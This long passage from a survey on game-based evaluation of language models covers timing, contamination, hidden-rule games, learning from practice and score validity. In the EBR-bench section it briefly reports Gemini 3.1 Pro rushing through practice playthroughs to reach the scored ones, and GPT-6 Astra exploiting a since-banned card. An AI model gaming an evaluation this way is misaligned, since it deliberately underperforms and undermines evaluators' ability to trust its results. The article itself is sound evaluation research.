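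The fastest models did not perform best. In ROAR, Gemma replied in less than a tenth of a second but collected almost no coins. In Pan and colleagues' test, the model with the top score, only 16.6, took 0.82 seconds, more than three times as long as the fastest.

A rule-based program written by ROAR's researchers scored 0.34 in the cooperative level at both real-time speeds, well ahead of every language model. It used information that was also available to the models and had to turn and aim through the same controls, so a score of 0.34 is achievable at these speeds.

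### Ways to handle time

Researchers don't have to choose between a full pause and a normal clock.

| Method | What happens | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Full pause | The game stops until the reply arrives | Decisions with unlimited time to think |
| Slower game | The game runs at a reduced pace | Decisions under a relaxed deadline |
| Charged delay | The game stops, then moves forward by a fixed or measured delay before the action takes effect | Decisions and the cost of delay, under a controlled clock |
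| Live clock | The game runs normally | The model, harness and servers together |
| Action chunks | The model sends several moves in one reply | How well the model predicts what will happen next |
| Fast controller, slow planner | A program or faster model plays while a slower model plans | The combined system, including how well the planner instructs the controller |

*Playing DOOM with 1.3M Parameters* (2026) slows a shooting game so that each decision covers about 571 milliseconds. Even at this pace, a tiny specialist model that replied in 29 milliseconds survived longest and got the most kills. Nemotron-120B, which took 26.7 seconds to reply, got none. Each model played only 3 to 10 games.

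*OmniGameArena* uses charged delay, which pauses the game while the model replies and then advances it by the time the model took. In one contest, this reduced each player's completed actions from about 42 to 18, and more games ended in low-scoring draws. *System1-Arena* (2026) has a similar mode for measured delays.

A model that sends its moves in action chunks, with several moves in each reply, doesn't need a new reply for every move, but it can't react to surprises partway through a chunk. Offline speedrunning is an extreme case, because the model writes out the whole run in advance. Fujinuma and colleagues count only the frames the run uses, so thinking time doesn't affect the score.

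Zhao and colleagues' AutoPILOT harness lets the model send one action, a fixed list of actions, or a short Python program that reads the screen and plays by itself. The program takes a step about every 0.4 seconds, while a reply from GPT-6.1 Sol takes a median of 6.1 seconds. The model gets control back when the program finishes or requests help, or when the scene changes sharply.

In a shooter called Praxis Fighter X, the model lost three times, then wrote a program that located its ship and the bullets by colour. The program dodged while firing and won 86 seconds into the test.

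The table compares this approach with VISTA on AFK-Bench, a set of 120 browser games grouped by what happens when the player does nothing. Both use GPT-6.1 Sol, and the scores are percentages of successful runs.

| Type of game | VISTA, paused | VISTA, live | AutoPILOT, paused | AutoPILOT, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing risks defeat | 56.7 | 16.7 | 73.3 | 62.5 |
| The game moves on, but doing nothing is safe | 55.8 | 37.5 | 63.3 | 60.0 |
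| Turn-based | 55.8 | 60.8 | 82.5 | 83.3 |

Real-time play lowered VISTA's score most in games that punish inaction and didn't lower it in turn-based games. AutoPILOT's score fell much less, but it also had an advantage unrelated to reaction time. Each run allowed 100 replies, and VISTA used one for every action. It ran out of replies in 208 of its 222 real-time failures. Giving it 300 replies raised its success rate on one set of 120 runs from 37.5% to 55.0%, still below AutoPILOT's 69.2% with 100.

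Repeated attempts account for much of AutoPILOT's success too. In games where inaction risks defeat, it won only 11.7% of runs without a restart, against 8.3% for VISTA. With up to 20 restarts, AutoPILOT won 54.2% and VISTA won 15.8%. AutoPILOT's high score therefore mainly reflects an ability to write a program and improve it after seeing it fail.

Pan and colleagues separate planning from play completely. GPT-6.1 Sol studied Jev's failed games, tried out corrections with the game paused and wrote instructions for Jev to use later. After two rounds, Jev's average on new tasks rose from 13.5 to 24.2 without any help from Sol during play. Sol developed separate instructions for each type of game, so this doesn't show that Jev would improve at an unfamiliar type.

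### Whose delay is it?

A reply time has several parts:

reply time = network + queue + reading the input + (output tokens / tokens per second)

The number of output tokens depends on the model, its reasoning setting and the harness's prompts. The number generated per second depends on the model's size and the hardware. The provider's traffic affects the queue, and the distance to its servers affects the network time. The test determines how much delay a player can tolerate. A live score reflects all of these factors.

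Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Realtime-Bench*, try to separate the model from the hardware. Their 50 tasks include 20 games and 30 web tasks, such as bidding in an auction. Besides a paused and a live clock, they use a "Token Clock", which charges every model the same time per token:

delay = output tokens / 64 seconds

In Gomoku, a board game similar to noughts and crosses, Gemini 3.8 Flash had 10 seconds to move. It used 1,501 tokens, took 12.5 seconds and missed the deadline. The Token Clock would count this reply as taking 23.5 seconds. A server producing 200 tokens a second could generate it in 7.5 seconds, so the same move could arrive in time.

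Across all 50 tasks, Claude Opus 5 at high reasoning effort succeeded 70% of the time with the clock paused, 14% live and 30% on the Token Clock. At low effort, it succeeded 44% of the time on the Token Clock. Server speed does not affect that clock, so the longer reasoning itself lowered its success rate. High effort helped Kimi K3, which improved from 24% to 36% on the same clock.

The Token Clock is fairer than a live clock for comparing how efficiently models use tokens, but it removes the speed advantage of small models, which usually produce each token faster than large ones on the same hardware. It also leaves out the time needed to read the input and can't test decision models that don't report token counts.

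How a benchmark should handle time depends on the purpose of the test. A game studio needs real-time results on the hardware its players will use, because a companion character that answers late is no use to players. A researcher comparing models has more reason to control the delay.

Live results are also harder to reproduce. ROAR gave each agent its own account to avoid usage limits and reported the speed of the internet connection, but couldn't control the load on the providers' servers. *OmniGameArena* excludes models from its delay test when the available timings include queues, network transfer or repeated requests. This makes the comparison cleaner but leaves out models available only over the internet.

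A useful report gives paused and live scores for the same tasks, along with the hardware, the test dates and the spread of reply times. The median alone can hide long delays. In ROAR, Qwen-3.5 27B's median reply time was 0.21 seconds, but one in ten replies took at least 0.48 seconds. Researchers could also publish every reply time so that others can apply the same delays on different hardware.

People still have a clear advantage when games keep moving. In Tang and colleagues' 20 games, human participants succeeded 72.0% of the time and the best agent 31.7%. The participants acted every 0.87 seconds on average, while the agents took between 2.9 and 11.1 seconds.

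## Is the model reasoning, remembering or learning?

A good score doesn't show where the model's knowledge came from. People have published walkthroughs, maps and wikis for nearly every famous game, and developers train language models on web text. A model that presents the right evidence in Ace Attorney may have spotted the contradiction itself or recalled the answer from a fan's transcript in its training data. Researchers call the presence of such material in the training data *contamination*.

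A model may start the first stage of Super Mario with knowledge of the rules, for example that touching an enemy is usually fatal. It may also have memorised the solution, such as where the pits are and when to jump. Or it may learn during play, for example by jumping higher after it hits a pipe. A model that reasons uses the rules and the current situation to work out a move it hasn't memorised.

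Whether recall is a problem depends on the purpose of the test. It does no harm if the model is being tested for use as a companion character. But a researcher who wants to predict how a model will handle an unfamiliar task needs to know how much of its score depends on having seen the game before.

Recall doesn't guarantee success. Guides to Pokémon Red have been online for decades, yet Claude Opus 4.6 spent months stuck in Victory Road. A remembered route is useful only if the model can tell where it is in the game. Some Pokémon harnesses instruct the model not to rely on its knowledge of the game, but researchers have no direct way to check that it complies.

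### Testing for memorised games

*lmgame-Bench* tests two of its six games for contamination. For Super Mario Bros., the researchers shuffled frames from the first level and asked models to put them back in order. A model that had memorised the layout should do well at this. Only a few models got the order even moderately right, and sorting accuracy did not correlate significantly with game performance. The researchers conclude that models rely on what is visible in the current frame.

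The evidence for that conclusion is limited because the Mario scores are very noisy. With the harness, GPT-4.1 averaged 2,126 over three runs with a standard deviation of 1,778, which could easily hide a real link between memory and play. A model might also know the level from a written walkthrough and still be unable to sort pictures of it.

Ace Attorney gave more cause for concern about memorisation. The researchers compared the models' output with fan transcripts using Sentence-BERT, a program that measures how similar two passages are in meaning. Models whose output was closer to the transcripts played better, and the correlation was especially strong among six of the models. The researchers then masked names, paraphrased the text and required the models to reason before answering. After these changes, the correlation disappeared, and the models' ranking instead followed the judged quality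 of their reasoning.

The original correlation doesn't prove recall, because a model that works out why a witness is lying will describe the same contradiction as the transcript. Paraphrasing also makes the output less similar to the transcripts, whatever the model remembers. The new ranking is better evidence that familiar wording had helped some models. However, the benchmark's main Ace Attorney scores come from single runs, so chance could also have changed the order.

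The researchers considered contamination negligible in Tetris, 2048, Candy Crush and Sokoban because these games have so many possible positions. That makes a model unlikely to rely on memorised positions, but it could still use memorised strategies. For example, guides to 2048 recommend keeping the largest tile in a corner, and this advice works even in positions nobody has written about.

### Remakes of popular games

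Another approach is to test models on games that didn't exist when the models were trained. Ying, Truong and colleagues (*AI GAMESTORE*, 2026) used a language model to produce such games quickly. They started with 7,500 entries from Apple's App Store charts in 15 countries and 500 independent games from the online shop Steam. They kept 100 after filtering for popularity, high ratings and suitability for short play.

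Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a simplified version of each game from a description. Automated tests checked for bugs, and then a person played the game and requested changes. Each game went through an average of 4.7 rounds of revision and took about half an hour to make.

For the human comparison, 106 people each played ten of the games once, for two minutes per game. Seven models played all 100 games three times each, also with two minutes of game time, but the game paused every second while they chose their moves. Ying and colleagues divided each score by the median human score and took the geometric mean across the games. The best model reached 8.5% of the human level.

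That figure combines two kinds of result. In 30% to 40% of the games, models scored less than 1% of the human median, while in most of the others they scored 10% to 30%. Because a geometric mean can't cope with zeros, the researchers count every score below 1 as 1. If a model scored 1 in 35 games and 27 in the other 65, its overall score would be:

1^0.35 × 27^0.65 = 8.5

An ordinary average of the same scores would be about 18.

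The remakes have new code but reuse the ideas behind the source games. In a separate study, people rated the remakes' mechanics 85.6 out of 100 for similarity to the originals, compared with 16.8 for unrelated games. Knowledge of the originals could therefore have helped the models, yet they still did badly. The scores are from February 2026, for models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, so they don't show how current models would do.

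### Games with hidden rules

Battleday and colleagues made the 70 games in DiG-bench by hand and gave each one its own rules. The player sees a short string of characters and chooses single-character actions, without being told the rules or the aim. In one game, lilies grow only on the graves of roses. In another, knaves start telling the truth when knights outnumber them.

Many of the games have a "creative mode" for experiments that don't use up the player's limited steps. In one level, the player already knows how to build a bridge, but the bridge is too short to cross a triple barrier. In creative mode, the player discovers that standing on a certain symbol triples the bridge's length. Back in the main game, the player carries the symbol to the barrier and crosses.

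Claude Opus 5 won 50 of the 70 games, the most of any model. To find out why models failed, Battleday and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro a short description of each game's rules and winning condition, but no strategy advice. Its wins rose from 18 to 69, and it almost stopped using creative mode. In the one game it still lost, it cleared seven of eight levels, up from two. Gemini could therefore use the rules once it had them, and it had mostly failed because it hadn't discovered them.

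At least one person beat each game on a first attempt, so the human record of 70 out of 70 combines the best results of many people. The players tended to be keen puzzle solvers, and the researchers used their results only to confirm that people could win. The closest equivalent for models takes the best model in the basic harness for each game, which gives a total of 57 out of 70. In the two hardest of the seven difficulty tiers, that total is 9 out of 20.

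### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 also leaves players to discover the rules and the goal, but its games are turn-based and appear on a two-dimensional grid. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it, excluding those who gave up or failed.

Earlier in 2026, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* shows that familiarity with other games could mislead them. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as a version of Breakout, the Atari game in which a ball knocks out bricks, and wasted actions testing ideas that didn't apply. Models could also complete a level without understanding it, so their success didn't carry over to later levels.

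Reading the grid may have been part of the difficulty. When Battleday and colleagues converted five of the public games into text, Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level in about as many steps as people took. Five games are too few to show how much of the benchmark's difficulty is visual.

By September, GPT-6 Astra had nearly solved the benchmark. ARC Prize tested it in two harnesses on games outside the public set. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The provider's harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and summarises long histories.

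| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra could solve nearly all the games when the harness preserved its reasoning, so most of its failures on them in the standard harness came from losing track of what it had worked out. A low score on a new game can reflect poor memory even if the model is good at discovering rules.

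Astra also needed little experience with each game. At maximum effort in the provider's harness, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. In the standard harness, it kept track of one game by inventing a shorthand for moving parts in its notes and writing plans such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2". Because the games have no instructions, this is strong evidence that Astra learned their rules during play.

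Doing well on one set of new games doesn't guarantee success on another. Prime Agent, a harness running Claude Opus 5, scored 95.5% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, but Battleday and colleagues found that on the two hardest tiers of DiG-bench it did no better than Opus 5 in their basic harness.

### A new game with an old strategy

Newly released commercial games are larger than most games made for research, and they soon attract expert players who can provide a human comparison. Ou and Chen report win rates in the original Slay the Spire of over 90% at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest. Recall is less likely to explain success in Slay the Spire 2, which came out in 2026. But players of the sequel also build a deck while climbing a tower, so much of what people have written about the first game is still useful.

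AgenticSTS, a study of Slay the Spire 2 by Cheng and colleagues, found that an agent won more often with written strategy guides, but the study included too few games to establish that the guides helped. If they did, the model must have lacked that strategic knowledge or failed to apply it unprompted.

A commercial release doesn't stay new for long. By July, Cheng and colleagues could already cite a community database for the game and several public projects in which language models played it. Developers may train later models on that material, so if a model from December beats one from March, the difference may partly reflect what players published in between.

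Cheng and colleagues also cite an evaluation with "Sounds Reasonable, Plays Terribly" in its title, which tested DeepSeek V4 on the game. A convincing explanation of a move isn't evidence that the move is good.

### Ten playthroughs of Earthborne Rangers

Older games can also be unfamiliar to models if few people have written about them. For EBR-bench, Epoch AI chose Earthborne Rangers, a relatively obscure card-based board game. It requires little spatial reasoning, so poor vision isn't likely to be the main obstacle. Mastering the game can take a person dozens of playthroughs, which leaves plenty of room to improve.

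A model plays the first five days of the game's campaign ten times. It has the rulebook, a card lookup tool and a map, but it has to discover the 21 scored objectives itself. The first eight playthroughs are for practice, and the final score is the better of the scores from the last two. The harness summarises the model's history several times per playthrough, and the model can write notes and read them later.

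A high score alone wouldn't show learning, because a model might have played just as well at the start. Epoch AI therefore runs a control in which the same model gets only two playthroughs and a prompt to score as high as possible immediately:

learning score = better of the last two playthroughs out of ten − better of two playthroughs without practice

If a model reaches nine objectives after practice and six without it, its learning score is three. Both numbers are the better of two results, so choosing the better result doesn't favour either condition. The control can miss very fast learning, because a model may already improve between its first and second playthroughs.

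### No learning in July

In the first results, reported in *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (Ou and Burnham, 2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 didn't improve over 30 playthroughs and stayed far below the 20 objectives an experienced player achieved. Newer models scored somewhat higher than those from a year earlier, but only because they started out better.

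Their main tactical problem was fatigue, the game's version of damage. Fatigue removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. The player starts with 24 cards, and the reported figures fit a simple formula in which each round uses one card in addition to those lost to fatigue:

rounds per day = 24 / (1 + fatigue per round)

| Player | Fatigue per round | Rounds per day |
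|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.6 | 15 |
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.1 | 7.7 |
| Random play | 3.5 | 5.3 |

A model that reduced its fatigue from 2.1 to 1.0 would get 12 rounds a day, but the models often pursued objectives without first dealing with the creatures and obstacles that were causing their fatigue.

The models also made poor use of their practice. The strongest deck might allow a score twice as high as the weakest, so an intelligent player would try many. Ou and Burnham sorted decks into 32 broad types and found that each model used a single type for between half and all of its practice playthroughs. In one experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro ended four practice playthroughs as quickly as possible to reach the ones that counted.

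In DiG-bench, Gemini won almost every game once it knew the rules. Models playing Earthborne Rangers already had the rules, but a strategy guide written by an experienced player raised their scores by only 2 to 3.5 objectives and left them far below the player's own score. Much of their difficulty therefore lay in applying what they knew. Epoch AI later wrote a guide with more specific steps, which helped more.

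### Gains by late 2026

Epoch AI reports that learning scores were zero or negative at the end of July. By October, in one experimental setting, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two, and other leading models achieved two or three more. Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* later described Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs.

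It is unclear how this fits with Opus 5.5's earlier gain of five objectives. Ou may have excluded that result because it came from a single experimental setting. Both findings still suggest a clear change since July, when no model improved with practice.

The smaller gains are less certain. If results varied between series with a standard deviation of three objectives, and each condition had five series, the 95% confidence interval for the learning score would be about ±4.4 objectives. A gain of two or three could be due to chance, and a gain of five would be barely significant. The largest of several gains is also likely to be larger than the model's true improvement.

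How well a model plays is also separate from how much it learns. GPT-6 Astra scored above the median human on average and sometimes matched the best, partly by exploiting a card that Epoch AI has since banned. Measuring how much it improved through practice requires a comparison with the two-playthrough control.

Epoch AI had to measure learning differently for the 15 human participants because people can't forget eight playthroughs and start again. It subtracted the better of each person's first two results from the better of their two scored results. Participants knew that their first playthroughs didn't count, whereas models in the control knew that theirs did. If people took the early games less seriously, the calculation would exaggerate their learning.

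Epoch AI reviewed records of the games and found that participants had made an earnest effort from the beginning. Even so, "almost as much as humans" compares two somewhat different measures and applies to at most ten playthroughs, which is less practice than many people need to master the game.

### The outside audit

In July, Epoch AI paid Generality Labs, which audits benchmarks, to examine EBR-bench. The auditors found no particular flaws in the tasks and called the game test "extremely well constructed". But they thought that, as a test of learning, it did not bring out the models' full ability.

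The auditors pointed out that a model could carry lessons forward only through its notes and the automatic summaries. They found that models left contradictions in their notes and often filled them with irrelevant anecdotes instead of long-term strategy. They suggested switching off the notes, the summaries or both to measure how much each contributes.

Epoch AI replied that its two-playthrough control, introduced a few days before the audit, served a similar purpose. A model couldn't realistically complete the test without notes or summaries. The control gives a model less opportunity to build up useful notes, but it can't show whether a later gain came from the notes or the summaries.

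The auditors also recommended many more playthroughs. Epoch AI tried series of 18 but stopped because the extra practice was expensive and made little difference.

The later gains partly support Epoch AI's decision not to make models reorganise their notes, since models learned without doing so. But better support for note-taking might have produced larger gains or revealed learning in July, so the auditors' objection remains unresolved. Epoch AI accepts that its benchmark probably doesn't measure the most that models can learn. A model with a learning score of zero might therefore still have learned under other conditions.

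### How long does a game stay new?

A new game makes it unlikely that a model is repeating a stored solution, but no game is new in every respect. Remakes copy the mechanics of popular titles, sequels share strategies with the originals, and even a game with invented rules may have keys, barriers and goals. These conventions can help a model or mislead it, as happened with GPT-5.5 and Breakout.

Battleday and colleagues suggest that developers now train models on so many interactive tasks that a new short game may resemble a mixture of earlier ones. A model that solves such a game may still be discovering its rules, but its success is weaker evidence that it could handle a very different task.

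New games also take more work to use as benchmarks. Researchers have to make them, check them for bugs and recruit people to play them, and there are no decades of expert records to compare against. Bugs can also appear when researchers build their own version of a published game, as Epoch AI did. The audit found a bug in Epoch AI's game engine that took until late August to fix.

Once researchers publish a game, developers can train on it. Ying and colleagues released only 10% of their games, and Battleday and colleagues released 21 of 70. Keeping the rest private protects them but makes it harder for outsiders to check their quality. The protection is also incomplete, because testing a model over the internet sends the game's observations to the provider's servers.

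Publishing some games and withholding others makes it possible to detect contamination later. Battleday and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro won a similar share of the public and private games. If a future model does much better on the public games than on private ones of equal difficulty, training on the public games has probably helped it.

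## Do game scores say anything about ability outside the game?

Keeping a game out of the training data makes it more likely that a model worked out its own moves, but few people need a model that plays Snake. Researchers mostly use games because they hope to learn something broader from the scores, such as how well a model plans or how useful it would be at work.

Psychologists who design tests distinguish two kinds of validity. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a score measures the ability that researchers say it measures. *Predictive validity* is the degree to which a score predicts results on a separate task. A score can have predictive validity without construct validity. Among children, shoe size predicts reading ability because older children have bigger feet and read better, but it does not measure reading ability. Similarly, a Tetris score could predict coding results just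 because newer models are better at both.

If a game score predicts another score only as a side effect of how developers currently build models, the prediction can fail without warning when they start building them differently. The reason the two scores correlate therefore matters, even to a company that just wants a good forecast when choosing a model.

### Comparing game scores with other tests

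*lmgame-Bench* compares the game results of eight models with their results on 20 other benchmarks, which cover factual knowledge, physics, maths, coding, images, language and puzzles. For each game and benchmark, the researchers calculated Spearman's rank correlation, which without ties is:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's rank in the game and its rank on the benchmark. The result is 1 if the models rank in the same order on both tests and −1 if the orders are opposite.

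Sokoban scores correlated strongly with maths and coding scores, and Candy Crush scores with coding. Tetris and 2048 scores correlated with two puzzle tests, EnigmaEval and NYT Connections, and Ace Attorney scores with a language test. These pairings are plausible, but with only eight models, a measured correlation of 0.75 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.95. Comparing five games with 20 benchmarks also gives 100 correlations, and about five of those would be statistically significant by chance alone.

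Whether a model reasons at length before it answers could explain much of the Sokoban result. The three of the eight models that don't (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-4o) all scored 0 in Sokoban with the harness, while the five that do scored between 2.3 and 8.0. Training a model to reason at length also raises its maths and coding scores, so Sokoban scores would correlate with both even if the game had little else in common with them.

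The researchers also tried to predict each game's ranking of the models from five kinds of benchmark: language, physics, vision, maths and coding. The predictions correlated with the actual rankings at 0.93 for Sokoban and between 0.82 and 0.87 for Tetris, Ace Attorney and Candy Crush. However, the formula has five adjustable weights and an offset, and it was fitted to only eight models, so five columns of random numbers would typically reach about 0.85. Random numbers would do less well if the researchers required the weights to be zero or positive, as all the published ones are, but even then only the Sokoban result stands out.

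The correlation for 2048 was only 0.25. The researchers still list it among the games whose rankings depend mainly on maths and coding, although their formula gives coding no weight in 2048.

A low correlation is also hard to interpret, because chance variation in the scores weakens it:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test A × reliability of test B)

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores between models that reflects real differences. If the true correlation between a game and another test is 0.8, but the game has a reliability of 0.4 and the test 0.9, researchers will observe a correlation of about 0.48. One study left Super Mario out of its rank correlations because the game's scores varied so much from run to run.

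### One capability or several?

Epoch AI combines scores from games and other tests into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It calculates the ECI for 264 models from 59 benchmarks, including BALROG, EBR-bench and a set of chess puzzles. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that the method resembles Item Response Theory, which examiners use to compare pupils who answered different questions. A model counts as more capable if it does well on hard benchmarks, and a benchmark counts as harder if capable models do badly on it.

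For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped logistic curve, which in its usual form is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and k is the steepness of the curve. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. A model whose capability is ten points above the difficulty should score 73% when k is 0.1 and 88% when k is 0.2.

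If a game's results lie close to its curve, a model's scores on other benchmarks predict its game score fairly well, which would be evidence of predictive validity, at least from one benchmark to another. Including a game in the index is not itself evidence, because the formula assumes a single capability. Epoch AI plots EBR-bench scores against the index, and models above the trend line play better than their general capability would suggest. A stricter comparison would calculate the index without EBR-bench.

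Epoch AI compares the ECI to an IQ test and describes it as a measure of broad capability, not of specific skills. A factor shared by many tests can't show whether a game measures planning, memory or something else. Suppose a game depends on two abilities:

game score = w × planning + (1 − w) × memory

Suppose also that three models have planning scores of 40, 60 and 80, and that each model's memory score equals its planning score. Their game scores will be 40, 60 and 80 whatever the weight w on planning. Game scores will therefore correlate perfectly with planning scores even if the game depends almost entirely on memory. A model with 80 for planning and 40 for memory would show how much the game depends on each, since it would score 76 if w were 0.9 and 44 if w were 0.1. Such uneven models are rare when developers improve all abilities at once.

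lmgame-Bench tries to get round this by splitting the scores into several hidden abilities. Its method, low-rank matrix factorisation, gives each model an amount (a) of each ability and each test a weight (b) for it. With two abilities, the predicted score is a₁b₁ + a₂b₂. The researchers interpret their four factors as language and general knowledge, coding, symbolic puzzles, and physical reasoning. By this analysis, Sokoban draws on the last two and Ace Attorney on the first.

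The difficulty is that different sets of abilities can predict exactly the same scores:

a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ = ½(a₁ + a₂)(b₁ + b₂) + ½(a₁ − a₂)(b₁ − b₂)

If the first two abilities were planning and memory, the two on the right would be a mixture of both and the difference between them. Both descriptions would fit any set of scores equally well. The researchers acknowledge that their factors are not unique and may not correspond to anything a person would recognise. They prefer solutions in which each test depends on few abilities, which makes the factors easier to name, though the names could still be wrong.

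*A benchmark is a sensor*, an essay on benchmark design, argues that most test scores depend on several capabilities at once, to different degrees. A coding score, for example, depends partly on skill in maths. Researchers can separate abilities better by experimenting on the game itself. They can switch off the harness's memory, or lengthen a level without making any single decision harder, and see how much the score falls.

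A single number also hides differences that matter to users. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scored 166 on the overall index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On software engineering alone, Fable led by 167 to 164.

A very high correlation between game scores and existing benchmarks is not always desirable. *Cross-Entropy Games for Language Models* (2025) argues that a new benchmark should measure something that existing ones don't capture accurately. A game that ranked models exactly as a maths exam does would be a valid but slow and expensive maths test.

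### Training on games and testing elsewhere

A correlation between scores on a game and another task can't show that both use the same skill. A training experiment gives stronger evidence, because researchers can vary a model's training on games and keep everything else the same.

Park and colleagues trained two small Llama models on recordings of strong models playing all of Orak's games, and on reworded copies of those recordings. They tested the small models on WebShop, a simulated online shop where an agent has to find and buy a product that matches a request.

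| Model | Easy set, before | Easy set, after | Hard set, before | Hard set, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0% | 8.4% | 0.0% | 12.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.7% | 0.5% | 1.9% | 0.0% |

Park and colleagues report that game training raised the larger model's shopping score from zero and improved its maths, but made the smaller model worse at shopping. They suggest that a model may need to be a certain size before game training carries over to other tasks.

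The larger model may have become better at making decisions, or it may only have learned to reply in a form that the software accepts. Suppose a purchase takes eight replies, one invalid reply ruins the attempt, and a model that always replied validly would buy the right product 20% of the time:

success rate = v⁸ × 0.20

Here v is the chance that a reply is valid. If v is 0.3, the success rate is about 0.001%, which rounds to zero. If training raises v to 0.9, the rate rises to 8.6%, although the model is no better at choosing products. Better decisions also don't easily explain the higher score on the hard set, since harder purchases should give the model more chances to choose wrongly.

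Park and colleagues attribute much of the improvement within the games to valid actions. Llama-3.2-1B's score in Darkest Dungeon rose from 0 to 93.4 after training, slightly above the trained 3B model's, and this rise is easier to explain if the untrained model could hardly produce a valid action. Neither model improved in StarCraft II or Baba Is You, where a valid but poorly chosen move gains little.

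Another of their experiments suggests that valid replies don't fully explain the gains. They trained the 3B model on the same amount of data from low-scoring runs, which should teach much the same reply format. In new Slay the Spire scenarios, the low-scoring data produced most of the benefit, with a score of 8.7 compared with 10.7 for high-scoring data. But low-scoring data gave only 18 compared with 40 in Street Fighter III, and 40 compared with 92 in Darkest Dungeon, so the quality of play in the training data evidently mattered in those two games. Park and colleagues don't report the same comparison for WebShop, so the cause of the shopping gains is still unclear. Counting invalid replies before and after training would help to identify it.

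lmgame-Bench used reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and training strengthens the behaviour that earned rewards. The model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. One copy practised Sokoban on a 6-by-6 board, and another practised a miniature Tetris on a 4-by-4 board with pieces only two squares long.

| Test | Before training | After Sokoban | After Tetris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, 6-by-6 board | 11.3 | 24.2 | 13.3 |
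| Tetris, one type of piece | 9.0 | 17.6 | 49.5 |
| Blocksworld, text version | 64.7 | 64.1 | 66.2 |
| Blocksworld, 1D version | 17.9 | 32.7 | 21.5 |
| Blocksworld, 2D version | 9.0 | 29.5 | 15.2 |
| WebShop | 7.0 | 19.1 | 13.4 |
| GSM8K, school maths | 89.5 | 89.0 | 89.0 |
| BIRD, database queries | 25.0 | 17.5 | 19.8 |

The researchers conclude that skills in planning and spatial reasoning carried over to other games, to planning tasks and to WebShop. Practising Sokoban improved play in Tetris much more than the reverse. *Cross-Entropy Games for Language Models* reports a similar imbalance between two of its text games. If both games measured only one shared skill, practice in either should help with the other by a more similar amount, but differences in difficulty or training could also cause an imbalance.

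The Blocksworld results are the most informative. Blocksworld is a puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks, and its three versions, judging by their labels, present the same kind of problem in words, in a line and on a grid. Sokoban practice more than tripled the score on the grid version but did not improve the score on the version in words. Better planning should have helped with all three, so the results suggest that the model mainly became better at reading boards written as rows of symbols.

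All the tests also used the same prompt format as the training, which could have helped the trained copies produce acceptable replies. WebShop, where both studies found gains, requires a long exchange of correctly formed actions, as a game does. Maths and database questions normally require only one answer, and the trained copies' scores on them stayed level or fell. Learning to act reliably inside a harness is useful, and an untrained model may well need it. But developers could probably teach it with fewer resources by using a few hundred examples from the task itself.

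### A champion with no other skills

A program can play a game very well without any general ability. Amber Eye, a specialist program by 8e9f, won 90 of 100 Slay the Spire runs at the hardest setting. Its design follows AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that mastered chess and Go by playing against itself. Amber Eye trained on 13.8 million games of practice. It doesn't know the seed, so it can't look up the next card, and it spends 30 to 60 minutes per run searching through possible moves.

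Amber Eye won 90 of 100 games of Slay the Spire, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 82% to 95% for its true win rate. The best language model on SpireClimb won 20% of its games at the hardest setting. Yet Amber Eye can't play another game, answer a question or plan a shopping trip, because its only inputs are Slay the Spire positions and its only outputs are moves.

A player can reach expert level in a long strategy game without any general ability to plan, so a high score is not sufficient evidence of that ability. A language model's score may still be informative. Teachers learn something from a child's arithmetic test even though a pocket calculator would get every sum right, because children don't acquire arithmetic the way a calculator does.

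How well a game score indicates ability outside the game depends on how the player became good at it. If a language model has mostly learned from general text and code, success in Slay the Spire suggests that it can apply broad knowledge to a long series of decisions. If its developer trained it on millions of runs of the game, its score would be little better evidence of ability at other tasks than Amber Eye's. Outsiders often can't tell which happened. Epoch AI accepts that its index has the same weakness, since developers can optimise for particular benchmarks and make a model look more capable than it is.

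### Strong players, unfinished work

Epoch AI has also tested models on its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects, that require a model to gather context and use tools. Graders compared the results with what Epoch AI expects of its employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65% on the grading criteria.

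Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the exercise in November with six models, including the two at the top of the ECI, an index of 59 benchmarks. None met the staff standard on any task. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied on the index, but Fable scored 17 points higher on the work tasks. If a difference that large does not show up in the index, it is unlikely to show up in scores from a single game.

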